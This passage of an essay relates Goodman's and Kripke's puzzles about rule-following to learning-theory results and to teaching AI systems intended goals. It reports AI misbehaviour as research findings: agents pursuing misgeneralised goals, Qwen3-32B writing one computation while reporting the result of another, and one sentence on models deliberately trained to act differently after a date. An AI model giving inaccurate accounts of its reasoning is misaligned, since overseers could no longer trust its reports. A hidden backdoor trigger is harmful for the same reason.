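Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard methods take two inputs, the data and a list of candidate rules, which statisticians call a model. One such method is to choose the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the list has a finite VC dimension, this method will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one on the list, given enough random examples. Choosing the rule that makes the most mistakes has no such guarantee. The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that the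 two methods are equally good, because they apply to methods with a particular list already built in. This kind of justification is relative to the list, but we can still use it to judge which methods make sensible use of the list.

The theorems also let us measure how strong an assumption is and how much it helps. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign verdicts to the 40 traces of three events or fewer, and three-state automata can produce at most 157,464 of them, fewer than one in six million. It is therefore a strong assumption that the person's rule has at most three states, but given that assumption, fourteen well-chosen verdicts can fix the rule exactly.

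If the examples are random, a standard argument gives the number needed for an approximate answer. Suppose a three-state rule disagrees with the person's on more than 5 per cent of the traces from some source. The chance that it gives the right verdict on 300 random traces from that source is less than one in 4.8 million. There are at most 157,464 three-state rules, so the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all 300 is below 4 per cent. A learner can therefore be over 96 per cent confident that any three-state rule that fits 300 random traces will be right about at least 95 per cent of traces from the same source. With no limit on the number of states, no number of random examples is enough for every rule and source, because the argument about twenty labels works for a sample of any size if the traces can be long enough.

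Nothing in Goodman or Wittgenstein lets us calculate how many examples are enough. The numbers in the theorems do depend on the alphabet, and someone could object on that ground that the theorems only restate the puzzles. But "if the rule has at most three states in this alphabet, then 300 examples are enough" is true whichever alphabet we use, and we could not have worked it out by thinking about grue.

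The puzzles also leave out how hard it is to compute a rule from the evidence. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled traces is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1993 that, on the same assumption, no fast method can even guarantee an automaton whose size is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest. Two learners with the same evidence, alphabet and preference for small automata may therefore adopt different rules only because they search differently.

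Some theorems have also settled questions philosophers had asked. Carnap wanted a formal measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and Putnam challenged him with a 1963 proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

Hans Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail, and hoped to show only that it succeeds whenever any method does. Belot's results rule this out for methods that predict a single next colour, since each of them fails on sequences that another one learns. For methods that give probabilities, Sterkenburg explains that something close to Reichenbach's idea is possible, because the bound on a gemologist's total loss also holds for a weighted average of all computable predictors, though that average is not itself computable.

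### Why convergence does not answer Kripke

Kripke's sceptic can grant all of this. In an appendix to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, a paper about language models, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) consider whether learning in the limit answers him. Language models learn from a finite record of how people have used words, and they ask whether results like Gold's could justify inferring a general rule from such a record.

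They accept that a learner can settle, with at most one change of mind, whether every item in an endless list has some property. But they object that this works only if the words in the question keep the same meaning as the list grows, and the sceptic disputes that the meaning stays the same.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a woman always answers "plus" questions with the sum. He plans to say yes until she gives an answer that is not the sum. She answers 5 to 68 + 57. This is a counterexample if the observer's word "sum" means sum. If it has meant quum, the result of quaddition, then he predicted 5. All the earlier cases fit both readings of his conjecture, so they do not show whether he should now give it up. A speaker of another language would reach the same verdict after translation, but this does not help, because translation presupposes that the words of both languages have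 settled meanings.

The objection is correct, but it applies to every theorem, including those of arithmetic, because they all use words and symbols with fixed meanings. It shows that learning theory does not answer Kripke, but it gives no reason to doubt what learning theorists have proved about learning a given target.

One theorem does reduce what a reply to the sceptic has to establish. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite. But if the person in charge wants a rule with at most three states, her verdicts on 121 short traces determine it for traces of every length, and she could give them all in an afternoon. The reply still needs a fact that limits her rule to at most three states.

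The finite size of her brain does not provide the limit. Forty two-position switches have more than a trillion possible settings, which is enough to implement a rule that changes after five hundred billion deliveries. The limit would have to come from something about what she wants, and the sceptic will ask what that is.

### Traces the designer never considered

Kripke's challenge applies to intentions as well as words, so the designer cannot answer it by saying that she knows what she wants even if her instructions were ambiguous. But intentions ordinarily cover cases that nobody has thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's *No Exit* at a certain theatre on Wednesday. She would not fulfil this intention by staying at home to grade logic exams, even if she had never thought about the exams. Similarly, a person who wants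 coffee brought to the office wants this on the 101st delivery, even if she has never counted that far. Only a sceptic about meaning in general could deny this, and on that view there is no fact that she wanted coffee at all.

Other traces are harder because of an everyday kind of indeterminacy that has nothing to do with scepticism. Suppose the robot collects a coffee, goes back for another and then reaches the office, producing the trace *c c o*. The three-state automaton for "coffee, then office" accepts this trace, but an automaton for "exactly one coffee, then office" rejects it. The person in charge may never have thought about second cups, and her purposes may not decide the matter, since she would not mind an extra coffee but would mind paying for it. If her answer would depend on how someone phrased the question, there may be no fact about whether her rule covers *c c o*.

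Gold's and Angluin's theorems assume a target that either accepts or rejects every trace. If a person's wishes are settled for some traces and not for others, the theorems describe learning something more definite than what she wants. We could count an automaton as correct if it agrees with her wherever her wishes are settled. Many automata would then be correct, and a learner would need to find only one of them. But the theory would need a way to tell which of her answers report a settled wish.

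### Can a teacher's answers define the rule?

Suppose she answers the robot's questions and then confirms the three-state automaton it proposes. One might say that her answers create a rule rather than describe one she already had, so the intended rule is whatever she says it is.

This cannot be right in general, because it makes her infallible. If she is tired and marks *o c* as right, her slip would make it correct to arrive at the office without coffee. But when she noticed, she would withdraw the answer and call it a mistake. So we might define the rule by the answers she would stand by after careful thought. We then need to define careful thought without calling it thought that gets her rule right. Dispositional accounts of meaning faced the same difficulty when they appealed to normal conditions.

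Her confirmation of the automaton raises the problem again. By confirming it, she accepted its verdicts on infinitely many traces, most of which she has never imagined. In one, the robot collects the coffee, passes the mail room forty times and arrives at the office with a cold cup. The automaton accepts this trace, but when it happens she says that this is not what she meant. If her confirmation defined the rule, she would be wrong about her own rule. It is more natural to say that she confirmed the proposal without seeing everything it implied.

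When her wishes don't settle a case, her answer can add to the rule, as a court adds to the law when a statute does not cover a case. Asked about *c c o*, she may simply decide that one coffee is enough, and her decision makes the trace wrong from then on. In section 186 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers whether every step in following a rule takes a new decision of this kind. A new decision seems necessary for a second cup of coffee but not for the hundred-and-first delivery.

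Barman and colleagues draw a related contrast from Kripke's own solution, which holds that a continuation is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They note that speakers face an ongoing practice, while a language model under test faces a benchmark, which is a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. Three labelled traces are also a frozen record. A robot that can go back and ask is closer to a speaker in a community, so the theory of queries has some bearing on Kripke's solution, even though it does not meet his challenge. But Angluin's theorem assumes a teacher whose answers never need correcting, so it leaves out the correction on which Kripke's solution depends.

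### The choices that come before a theorem

The strongest argument for the philosophers is that their puzzles are about choices every theorem takes as given, namely the letters, the candidate rules and the standard of correctness. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction within learning theory, arguing that a method can be justified relative to a model but no model is justified absolutely, because every model is a bad one in some situations.

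Philosophers have also explained why nobody should expect an absolute justification. Elliott Sober argues that Hume made a logical slip. Every induction needs some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that someone is everyone's mother. If Goodman's riddle is sound, a bare principle of uniformity would be empty anyway.

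If Sober is right, a gemologist relies on an assumption about emeralds and the robot relies on one about the person in charge, and each assumption has to be defended separately. The defence will use further inductions with further assumptions, so an endless regress replaces Hume's circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, because no one has to rest everything on a single enormous and untestable claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this doesn't settle the matter but is much closer to how inquiry proceeds. It also fits their account of methods that take a model as an input.

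The philosophers' advantage is smaller for the alphabet and the list of candidates than this suggests. Theorists can calculate how much a change of letters can add to the size of an automaton, and they can show that a list with infinite VC dimension is too rich to be learned from any number of random examples. But they cannot choose between equally narrow lists, such as the English speaker's and the grue speaker's. Goodman's criterion of entrenchment favours the English speaker's list, and engineers follow it when they give the robot a label for coffee and none for coffee-until-the-hundredth-delivery. The old dispute about the riddle is over whether entrenchment also gives a reason to expect success.

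Learning theory does not explain what makes a continuation correct, and it is not meant to, because every theorem defines a correct answer as one that agrees with a given target. This does no harm in the case of emeralds, which have colours whatever anyone says about them. For an intended rule, however, the target depends on what makes a person's wish a wish for that rule rather than another, and the philosophers disagree about that. They show that the target needs an account, and that the obvious candidates, such as past use, the person's next answer or a table she has signed, fail to provide one.

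### The puzzles and the theorems side by side

The table sets out what each puzzle and each type of theorem asks, and what it has to assume.

| Puzzle or theorem | Question it answers or raises | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman's riddle | Which of the generalisations that fit should we project? | Past cases bear on new ones, and our words have settled meanings |
| Kripke's puzzle | What makes it true that someone meant one rule and not another? | Such a fact must fix the right answer in every case and show why that answer is justified |
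| Infinitely many consistent automata | Can a finite sample single out a rule? No. | No limit on the number of states |
| Limit on the number of states | How many verdicts fix the rule? | The rule is within the limit in the chosen alphabet |
| Identification in the limit (Gold) | Can a learner eventually settle on the right rule? | Every trace eventually appears with its correct verdict |
| Queries (Angluin) | Can a learner find the rule exactly by asking? | A teacher who never errs and can judge a complete automaton |
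| Equivalence of reward machines or reward functions | Which differences never show in behaviour? | A known environment and a known link from goals to behaviour |
| Fewest retractions (Schulte) | Which conjecture is the most efficient one now? | A fixed list of possible sequences, and a cost for every change of mind |
| Statistical learning | How many random examples make a fitting rule probably accurate? | New cases come from the same source, and the list of rules has finite VC dimension |
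| No free lunch, averaged (Wolpert, Schaffer) | Does any learner do better than another on average? No. | All learning situations are equally likely |
| No free lunch, without averages (Belot) | Does any learner succeed wherever some learner does? No. | Every sequence, or every computable one, is possible |
| NP-hardness of the smallest automaton | Can a learner always find the simplest rule quickly? No. | P ≠ NP |

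## How do trained systems continue a rule their examples leave open?

A trained network gives an answer in every new case, even when the rules that fit its examples disagree. Researchers can therefore test which rule the answer matches, but it is harder to tell which rule, if any, produced it.

### An agent that followed its guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in an order that changed at random between episodes. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the landscape sometimes contained a second bot, the expert, which visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert disappeared.

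While the expert was there, this behaviour fitted two rules, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the other bot goes", which were equivalent in the training environment, like the coffee rule and the mail rule in the corridor. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept receiving penalties, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

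Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, even though their feedback in training was correct. Shah and colleagues contrast this with the same agent's behaviour when they turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map, which no sensible goal explains.

They use "goal" only to describe behaviour. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view the system as doing that task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it would need only a little further tuning to do it well.

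A trained system can also learn a goal that falls between the obvious candidates. In one grid game, an agent collects apples and avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so playing well mostly meant collecting shields. When it was run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and the shields were useless, and so it collected fewer apples. It took fewer shields than it would have if it had always put shields first, but more than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem, because those episodes included stretches without monsters.

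The short episodes did contain evidence against "shields always come first", since the agent was sometimes rewarded for eating an apple and never for picking up a shield. But training only favours behaviour that scores well, which is a weaker standard than agreeing with every example. A network can therefore end up with a rule that its training data contradict, as long as following that rule lowers its score only slightly.

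The same thing can happen without any reward, when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues about expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each one the computer asked for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. Several rules fit these dialogues: ask for every unknown value, ask exactly two questions, or ask at least one question before answering. Given expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values, so it had not learned to ask exactly two questions. Given an expression with none, it asked things like "What's 6?" before it answered. The prompt had also told it to give the value once it knew all the variables, but it followed the pattern in the examples instead.

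Shah and colleagues designed many of their tasks to bring out the failure, so these cases show that the failure happens but not how often. They found the sphere-visiting agent by accident, in earlier work on agents that learn from one another.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether agents that score low on the intended task have learned a different goal or have simply stopped functioning. The researchers also scored the agents on a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in some levels of a game and conflicts with it in others. They never used the proxy in training. The agents did well where the two goals coincide, and they scored well on the proxy where the goals conflict. This is good evidence that they had learned a different goal, because an agent that had broken down would score badly on both.

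### Addition beyond the training length

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained language models on 50,000 addition problems written as text, with numbers of up to *n* digits. They then tested the models on three groups of 2,000 problems, with numbers of up to *n* digits in the first, one or two digits longer in the second, and three or four digits longer in the third. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

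For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, *n* was 20. The table gives its scores with three kinds of input.

| Input during training and testing | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums as ordinary text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Text plus features that encode each number's value | 98.5% | 73% | 10% |
| Text plus a marker of each digit's column | 92% | 73% | 34% |

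Larger models had the same problem. The accuracy of Lucie-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, fell from 99 per cent to 14 per cent and then to 2 per cent.

A machine that checks decimal sums column by column, starting from the units, needs three states, just as the binary one did. As with the robot's three-state rules, a learner that considered only machines of that size could infer addition from sums of up to four digits, and would then add numbers of any length. A language model's preference for some continuations over others does not come from a restriction of this kind. Column markers bring the model closer to having one. They show which digits belong together, though not how to carry, and this raised the model's score on 21- and 22-digit numbers from zero to 73 per cent.

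In another experiment, the prompt stated the rule, so the models did not have to infer it. The rule was a procedure for adding two numbers using four registers, which hold the remaining digits of each number, the carry and the answer so far. Each step adds the last remaining digit of each number and the carry, puts the resulting digit in front of the answer, and removes the two digits used. The model had to write out the registers after every step and then give the sum. Barman and colleagues used 100 sums of each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent right with five digits and 39 per cent right with 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero.

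Qwen3-32B's written steps show that it mostly did not use the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. Across all lengths, it removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but its carry was right in only 49 per cent of steps, about what guessing would achieve. For 55900 + 40560, it put a zero in front of the answer at every step, finished with registers that give 100000, and then stated the correct sum, 96460.

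These results have several limits. The models are small or older ones with openly available weights, and they had no calculator or other tools. In the prompting experiments, Barman and colleagues switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. They also acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to apply the addition procedure to it, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

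They trained a linear probe to read the last digit of the sum from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B at the point where the answer begins. After ordinary training the probe was right 13 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With the added number features it was right 85 per cent of the time, yet that model's accuracy on sums still fell from 98 per cent to 27 per cent one or two digits past its training range, and then to almost nothing. So better information about the sum was not enough to keep the model accurate on longer numbers. The probe's 13 per cent after ordinary training is harder to interpret, because that model got 94 per cent of sums right within its training range. It writes the last digit last, and may not work it out until then.

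### A different rule, or the right one badly applied?

When Qwen3-0.6B fails on 21-digit numbers, it may have learned a quus-like rule that matches addition up to 20 digits and gives other answers beyond that. It may instead have learned addition but be unable to carry it out on longer numbers. Or it may have learned no single rule. Barman and colleagues cite Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics rather than one general algorithm.

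The way accuracy falls on longer sums gives some indication of how a model continues the rule. By a new calculation, a model that knew how to add but had the same small chance of a slip in every column, and got 76 per cent of sums right up to 20 digits, would still get more than half of the 21- and 22-digit sums right. Qwen3-0.6B got none of them right. Occasional slips therefore cannot explain its collapse, and something must change at about the length where training stopped. Qwen3-32B, given the procedure in its prompt, was 90 per cent accurate at five digits. If that reflected a constant chance of a slip, its accuracy at 35 digits would be 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, which is not far above the 39 per cent it scored. But its written steps were mostly wrong even where its sums were right, so its answers probably came from some process other than the procedure in the prompt.

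A sharp change at the edge of the training range could mean that the model learned a different rule or that it broke down. It may have had no practice in lining up a twenty-first column. The success of the column markers supports this explanation only weakly, because the model with markers was trained separately on different input. Its results show what a model can learn from that input, not what the other model had learned.

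A network could learn a quus-like rule. Researchers have deliberately trained language models to behave one way before a certain date and another way after it, which is a grue-like rule. It would be different for a network to pick up such a rule by accident, from examples on only one side of the boundary. A score of zero beyond the boundary is poor evidence that this has happened, because it shows only that the network did not give the sum, and a rule would have to specify which answer to give instead.

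The check with the proxy goal suggests a better test, which is to write down a rival rule in advance, such as "add only the last twenty digits of each number", and count how often the model's wrong answers match it. If they matched nearly every time on new sums, it would be reasonable to say the model was following that rule. The agent that trailed the anti-expert passes a test of this kind, because a broken agent would be unlikely to go from sphere to sphere behind another bot. Barman and colleagues report only the share of exactly correct answers in the length tests, so we can't tell from their results whether the errors have a pattern.

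We could also apply Shah and colleagues' criterion here. If a little extra training on 21-digit sums restored the model's accuracy on much longer ones, we might say that it could add all along. But those extra sums are new evidence that rules out the quus-like rival, so quick success could also mean that the model learned the right rule quickly once the examples excluded the other one.

Sometimes the model writes its rule down. Barman and colleagues asked models to turn a word problem into a formula and then apply the formula to a new problem of the same form. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got the right answer for 181 of those 191 with ordinary quantities, and for only 90 when the largest quantity had thirteen digits. The model seems to have applied the right rule badly, but the formula is only some evidence of how it reached its answers, because in the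 addition experiment the same model wrote out one computation and reported the result of another.

Correct answers are weak evidence in the same way. In a geometry test, the prompt gave a criterion, such as one for deciding whether three points lie on a line, and the model had to show its working before answering yes or no. OLMo-2-32B answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, but its working was sound in only 18 per cent. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

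We can therefore use behaviour to decide between rules that somebody has stated. We cannot use it to exclude every rival, because any record of errors also fits some other function computed without error, as Kripke argued about machines that break down. An engineer has the narrower question of whether the model has trouble representing long numbers or has learned another rule. A calculator or better number features will fix the first problem. If the model has learned another rule, it needs examples on which that rule and the intended one differ.

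### Small automata in a prompt

Language models have already seen many sums before anyone tests them on addition. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested how models continue unfamiliar rules by randomly generating automata, each with three states and an alphabet of three letters. In one task, the model sees thirty letters, with an output of 0 or 1 after each of the first 29, and has to supply the last output. In the other, it sees thirty accepted strings of ten letters and has to complete a new string so that the automaton accepts it.

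The models were compared with two simple programs. One takes a majority vote among all the three-state automata that fit the examples. The other, a 6-gram, looks for earlier occurrences of the last five characters and copies what came next. If it finds none, it tries shorter runs.

| Method | Last verdict correct | String completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among all consistent three-state automata | 96% | 100% |
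| 6-gram | 93.5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5, told that the rule is a three-state automaton | 97% | 66% |
| GPT-5, told the same thing as a story about rooms and doors | 97% | 87.5% |

The vote gets 4 per cent of the verdicts wrong, although it has the right list of candidate automata. In those problems, the 29 verdicts do not settle the thirtieth, and most of the automata that fit them disagree with the one that Gupta and colleagues drew. This error rate directly measures how much the examples leave open, given the limit on states.

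GPT-5's gain on the first task came from being told the limit on the number of states. Without that information, it scored 84 per cent whether or not it reasoned step by step. Once the prompt said that the rule was a three-state automaton, it did as well as the vote. So it could work out which small automaton fitted, but it did not limit itself to small automata unless told to. In theory, a limit on states lets finite evidence fix a rule, and the limit had the same effect here in practice.

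Nothing in the prompt without the hint excluded other rules, so in principle GPT-5's answers to it were not really wrong. But the 6-gram had no hint either and did better. It predicts the next character from the last few, which fails for some automata, such as one that tracks whether the number of *a*'s is even, but works often enough for random three-state ones. GPT-5's way of generalizing, whatever it was, suited these problems less well.

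In the second task, completing strings, the hint that helped with verdicts seems to have hurt GPT-5's performance, and only the story about rooms and doors helped. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on just thirty automata, so its scores are uncertain by several points in either direction.

Transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn this sort of task if they are trained on it. The RegBench benchmark uses automata with 4 to 12 states and, according to *ZeroS* (2026), gives the network 10 to 20 strings from each. The network trains on many automata and is then tested on new ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that some architectures adapt to a new automaton faster than others, with the biggest advantage at around the fourth string. Training on many automata in effect teaches the network which rules to expect, whereas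 a general-purpose model learns its expectations from ordinary text, where random automata are rare.

### When the examples leave nothing open

In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed the underdetermination. Models see pairs of strings, before and after a transformation, and have to state the rules behind it, such as "write *a* as *b* when it comes after *b*". The prompt gives the alphabet, the type of rule, and the number *k* of neighbouring letters that can matter. For the simplest type, where each output letter depends only on the last *k* input letters, the results for all strings of up to *k* letters determine the transformation, given this information. With two letters and *k* = 2, six examples are enough.

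With four letters, *k* = 4 and three rules to find, 340 examples are enough, and Hua and colleagues supplied twice as many. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found between 63 and 73 per cent of the rules. Its full set of rules reproduced all the examples in one case out of ten for two types of transformation and in three out of ten for a third. The other five models' rules never did. The models failed to find the only consistent rule, rather than choosing the wrong one of several, although a fast algorithm for finding it is known. Many of their mistakes were rules that applied too widely because the model had left out part of the condition.

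Extra examples made the models worse. For the simplest type of rule, a stricter test cannot be the reason, because the minimal set already rules out every wrong rule of the permitted kind. Length alone also explains little of the drop. When Hua and colleagues lengthened the prompt by repeating the same examples, scores fell much less than when they added new ones. In Gold's setting, more evidence can only remove wrong candidates, but a model that has to find a pattern by reading through a thousand strings has more material to confuse it.

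OpenAI and others have released much stronger models since o3-mini and GPT-5, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would handle a small automaton. More recent tests use richer tasks and point to a similar gap between applying a rule and finding one. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), agents act in simulated environments whose rules they have to discover. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest. Frontier models succeeded almost every time when the researchers told them the rules, but did much worse when they had to infer them. Human participants managed to work out the rules by trial and error. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) gave models a description of a rule in words and had them build the automaton. GPT-5.1 got 84 per cent of 90 textbook-style problems right, though it may have seen many of them in training.

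*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games in which a player has to work out from past episodes which weapon defeats which guardian, or in what order to carry out the steps of a task. The paper criticises earlier tests for using demonstrations that fit several rules, since it is then unclear whether a model that fails has reasoned badly or has picked another rule that fits. It scores how efficiently the models win and also asks them to state the rule. It concludes that the models did infer some rules, but only to a very limited extent, and that they sometimes seemed to succeed by relying on cues in the context instead.

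All of these models except the agents in *OdysseyArena* work from evidence that somebody else has chosen. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) lets an agent choose its own probes before it decides, much as Angluin's learner chooses its queries. The hidden rule may be a weighted sum of several inputs, or it may depend on the weakest input, the strongest, or the first in some order of priority to pass its threshold. A single observation often fits more than one of these rules. An agent can tell them apart by varying one input at a time, provided it thinks of the rival rules and chooses a probe for which they give different results.

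## What does each puzzle imply for teaching a machine an intended objective?

Goodman's riddle, the learning theorems and Kripke's puzzle each suggest different precautions for teaching a robot by example. The delivery robot is simple enough to show which errors each precaution catches and misses.

### Check the event names before the examples

The two gemologists drew opposite conclusions from the same stones because they recorded them with different labels. Engineers cannot detect unsuitable labels from examples recorded with them, so they should examine the labelling function before collecting any examples.

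Suppose the robot logs *c* whenever it stops at the coffee machine. On most days it also collects coffee there. One morning the machine has no beans, but the robot still stops, logs *c*, takes an empty cup to the office and logs *o*. The automaton for "coffee, then office" accepts *c o*. More verdicts will not help, because a full cup and an empty cup produce the same trace. An engineer could have found the fault without any verdicts by switching the machine off, sending the robot to it and reading the log.

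The same check works for any event name. The engineer thinks of a change that would separate the name from what the person cares about, makes it once, and sees what the robot writes. Nobody can think of every such change, just as nobody can list every date for grue. But each check takes one run, while a learner that relies on verdicts needs a log of more than a hundred deliveries to discover that two rooms swapped after the hundredth.

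Methods that learn their own event names need the same check. Shehab and colleagues' method looks for labels that account for an expert's behaviour. In the corridor, a courier passes the coffee machine on every trip to the office, whatever her errand, so a two-state machine and a label for the office account for everything she does. The method can therefore leave out a label for coffee, and without one it cannot represent the intended rule. For richer settings, Shehab and colleagues suggest learning the labels from what the robot perceives, perhaps with the help of pre-trained models. Such models would probably bring in categories that people already use. Relying on those categories is close to Goodman's advice to trust entrenched predicates, and it has the same weakness, since a familiar category may be the wrong one for the task.

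### Choose examples on which the rivals disagree

In the corridor, a robot that walks straight to the office logs the trace *c m o*, which at least four rules accept. The table shows which of them accept each of two traces that the robot can produce only if someone adds a door.

| Rule | *c m o* (corridor) | *c o* (door from coffee machine to office) | *m o* (door from lobby to mail room) |
|---|---|---|---|
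| Coffee, then office | right | right | wrong |
| Mail, then office | right | wrong | right |
| Both coffee and mail, then office | right | wrong | wrong |
| Reach the office | right | right | right |

Two well-chosen examples can eliminate rules that a thousand typical ones cannot. If the person in charge opens the door beside the coffee machine and marks *c o* right, that verdict eliminates the mail rule and the rule that requires both. It doesn't eliminate "reach the office", but marking *m o* wrong does.

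People who teach by example tend to show typical cases, on which rival rules agree. The agent that learned to follow another bot around coloured spheres, for example, was never trained with a bot that went the wrong way. But a teacher can choose an example that separates two rules only if she or the learner has thought of both. Neither new door, for instance, separates "coffee, then office" from the hundred-delivery rule.

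A learner can get more out of an example by assuming that the teacher chose it to be helpful. Suppose the robot can move freely, and the only trace the person shows it is *c o*. "Reach the office" also fits this trace, but someone who wanted only that could have shown *o* by itself. She included coffee anyway, so coffee probably matters. This inference is often sound, but it depends on a model of the teacher that can be wrong. If the coffee machine stands in the only doorway, its appearance in the trace is not evidence that she wants coffee.

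### Report every rule that survives

When a learner outputs only one automaton, the output doesn't show how much of it is a guess. The theorems suggest a more informative output: the class of rules the learner considered, the limit on their size, and all the rules within those bounds that still fit the examples. The learner can then answer the cases on which these rules agree and ask about the rest.

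The following example is a new calculation. An engineer wrongly assumes that the person's rule needs at most two states. The robot has the three original examples, with *c m o* and *m c o* marked right and *o c* marked wrong. Exactly 26 different two-state rules fit them. All 26 accept *c m o o o*, because a two-state automaton cannot tell one visit to the office from three in a row, so the learner needs no help with that trace. They split evenly on the empty trace, which makes it the best thing to ask about. If the person answers according to "coffee, then office", the list shrinks like this:

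| Trace the learner asks about | Her verdict | Two-state rules left |
|---|---|---|
| the empty trace | wrong | 13 |
| *c* | wrong | 8 |
| *o* | wrong | 2 |
| *c o* | right | 0 |

After the third question, the two remaining candidates are "the robot has passed the mail room" and "the robot has passed the mail room an odd number of times". Both reject *c o*, so a learner that asks only when its remaining candidates disagree would mistakenly reject *c o* with full confidence.

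Agreement among the survivors is only as reliable as the limit the learner assumed. Asking a few questions about traces on which all the survivors agree is worthwhile, because a surprising answer can show that the assumed class is wrong. When no candidates remain, the learner should report to the engineer that its limit was false. If it moves on to larger automata without telling her, she misses the most useful result of the exercise.

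Shehab and colleagues show that a learner can track which candidates still fit the evidence in a more realistic setting. On the patrol task with unknown labels, 1,152 candidates fitted the record at depth six, and the questions their method chose usually cut these to 36. All 36 were the same machine under different names, since there are six ways to name its states and, once the first label is fixed, six ways to name its labels. Counting the candidates left would therefore overstate the remaining uncertainty.

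Disagreement among the kept candidates can also understate the disagreement among all the candidates that fit the record. In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the early record, and the researchers kept 10,000. Those 10,000 might all agree about a history on which the discarded candidates are divided.

Asking takes time, and the person in charge may be in a meeting. Sometimes the robot can avoid asking by acting in a way that every remaining rule accepts. If it is unsure which of the four rules in the earlier table is right, it can go past both the coffee machine and the mail room, since all four accept *c m o*. This requires a detour and doesn't help the robot learn which rule is right. It also fails if one remaining rule forbids what another requires.

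### What a sentence contributes

The person could also say "bring coffee to the office". *L*LM* (2024) describes an algorithm that learns automata from a description like this, labelled examples and expert demonstrations. The algorithm sends simple questions to a language model, which can output yes, no or unsure. The resulting automaton fits the labelled examples regardless of these outputs.

In the experiments, giving the model a description of the task made the automaton easier to learn. Allowing more questions improved the results, and so did letting the model say it was unsure. The last finding fits the advice to abstain, because the learner cannot tell a forced guess from an answer the model knows.

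Language adds several things that traces lack. A sentence can rule out "mail, then office" without a demonstration, and it covers the hundred-and-first delivery as naturally as the first. Its omissions are also informative, since someone who wanted the mail as well would normally have said so. Its words have a long record of use, so in Goodman's terms it supplies entrenched predicates. Language can even supply the size limit that the theorems need. GPT-5 predicted the verdicts of small automata much better after being told in its prompt that the rule had three states.

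The guarantee in *L*LM*, however, covers only the examples. For every other trace, the verdict depends on how a language model reads the description. "Bring coffee to the office" seems to settle *c o* and *m o*, but it does not cover a second cup or a cold one. A careful model would answer "unsure" about those, and an overconfident one would decide them on the person's behalf. So the description does much of what the examples did, and like them it leaves open the cases nobody considered.

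### Why more written rules do not finish the job

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that the natural response of writing more rules, such as "one cup only" and "deliver it hot", can never be enough, because of Wittgenstein's regress, in which every rule for applying a rule needs interpreting too. They call the result the Interpretation Problem. A capable machine may find a valid reading of its instructions that we would not approve of.

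Badea and Artus give an example from American football. In the game's early years, players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules did not forbid this "flying wedge", and nobody could have deduced it from them. It was dangerous, dull to watch and very effective, so the authorities banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued these qualities until the wedge threatened both.

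The example supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. The old rules plainly allowed the flying wedge, so nobody doubted how to apply them, but they no longer served the purpose of the game. Similarly, the delivery robot's automaton accepts a cold cup of coffee that the person rejects. This gap between a rule and its purpose does not depend on scepticism about meaning, so it is a stronger reason for caution than the philosophical argument they offer.

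Badea and Artus also propose a "Law of Interpretative Exposure", according to which the risk grows in proportion to a machine's causal connection to the world. They give no way of measuring either quantity, so they haven't justified "in proportion", but the practical advice is sound. A robot that can open only the lobby door will do less harm with a strange reading of its task than one that can also order supplies and sign for parcels.

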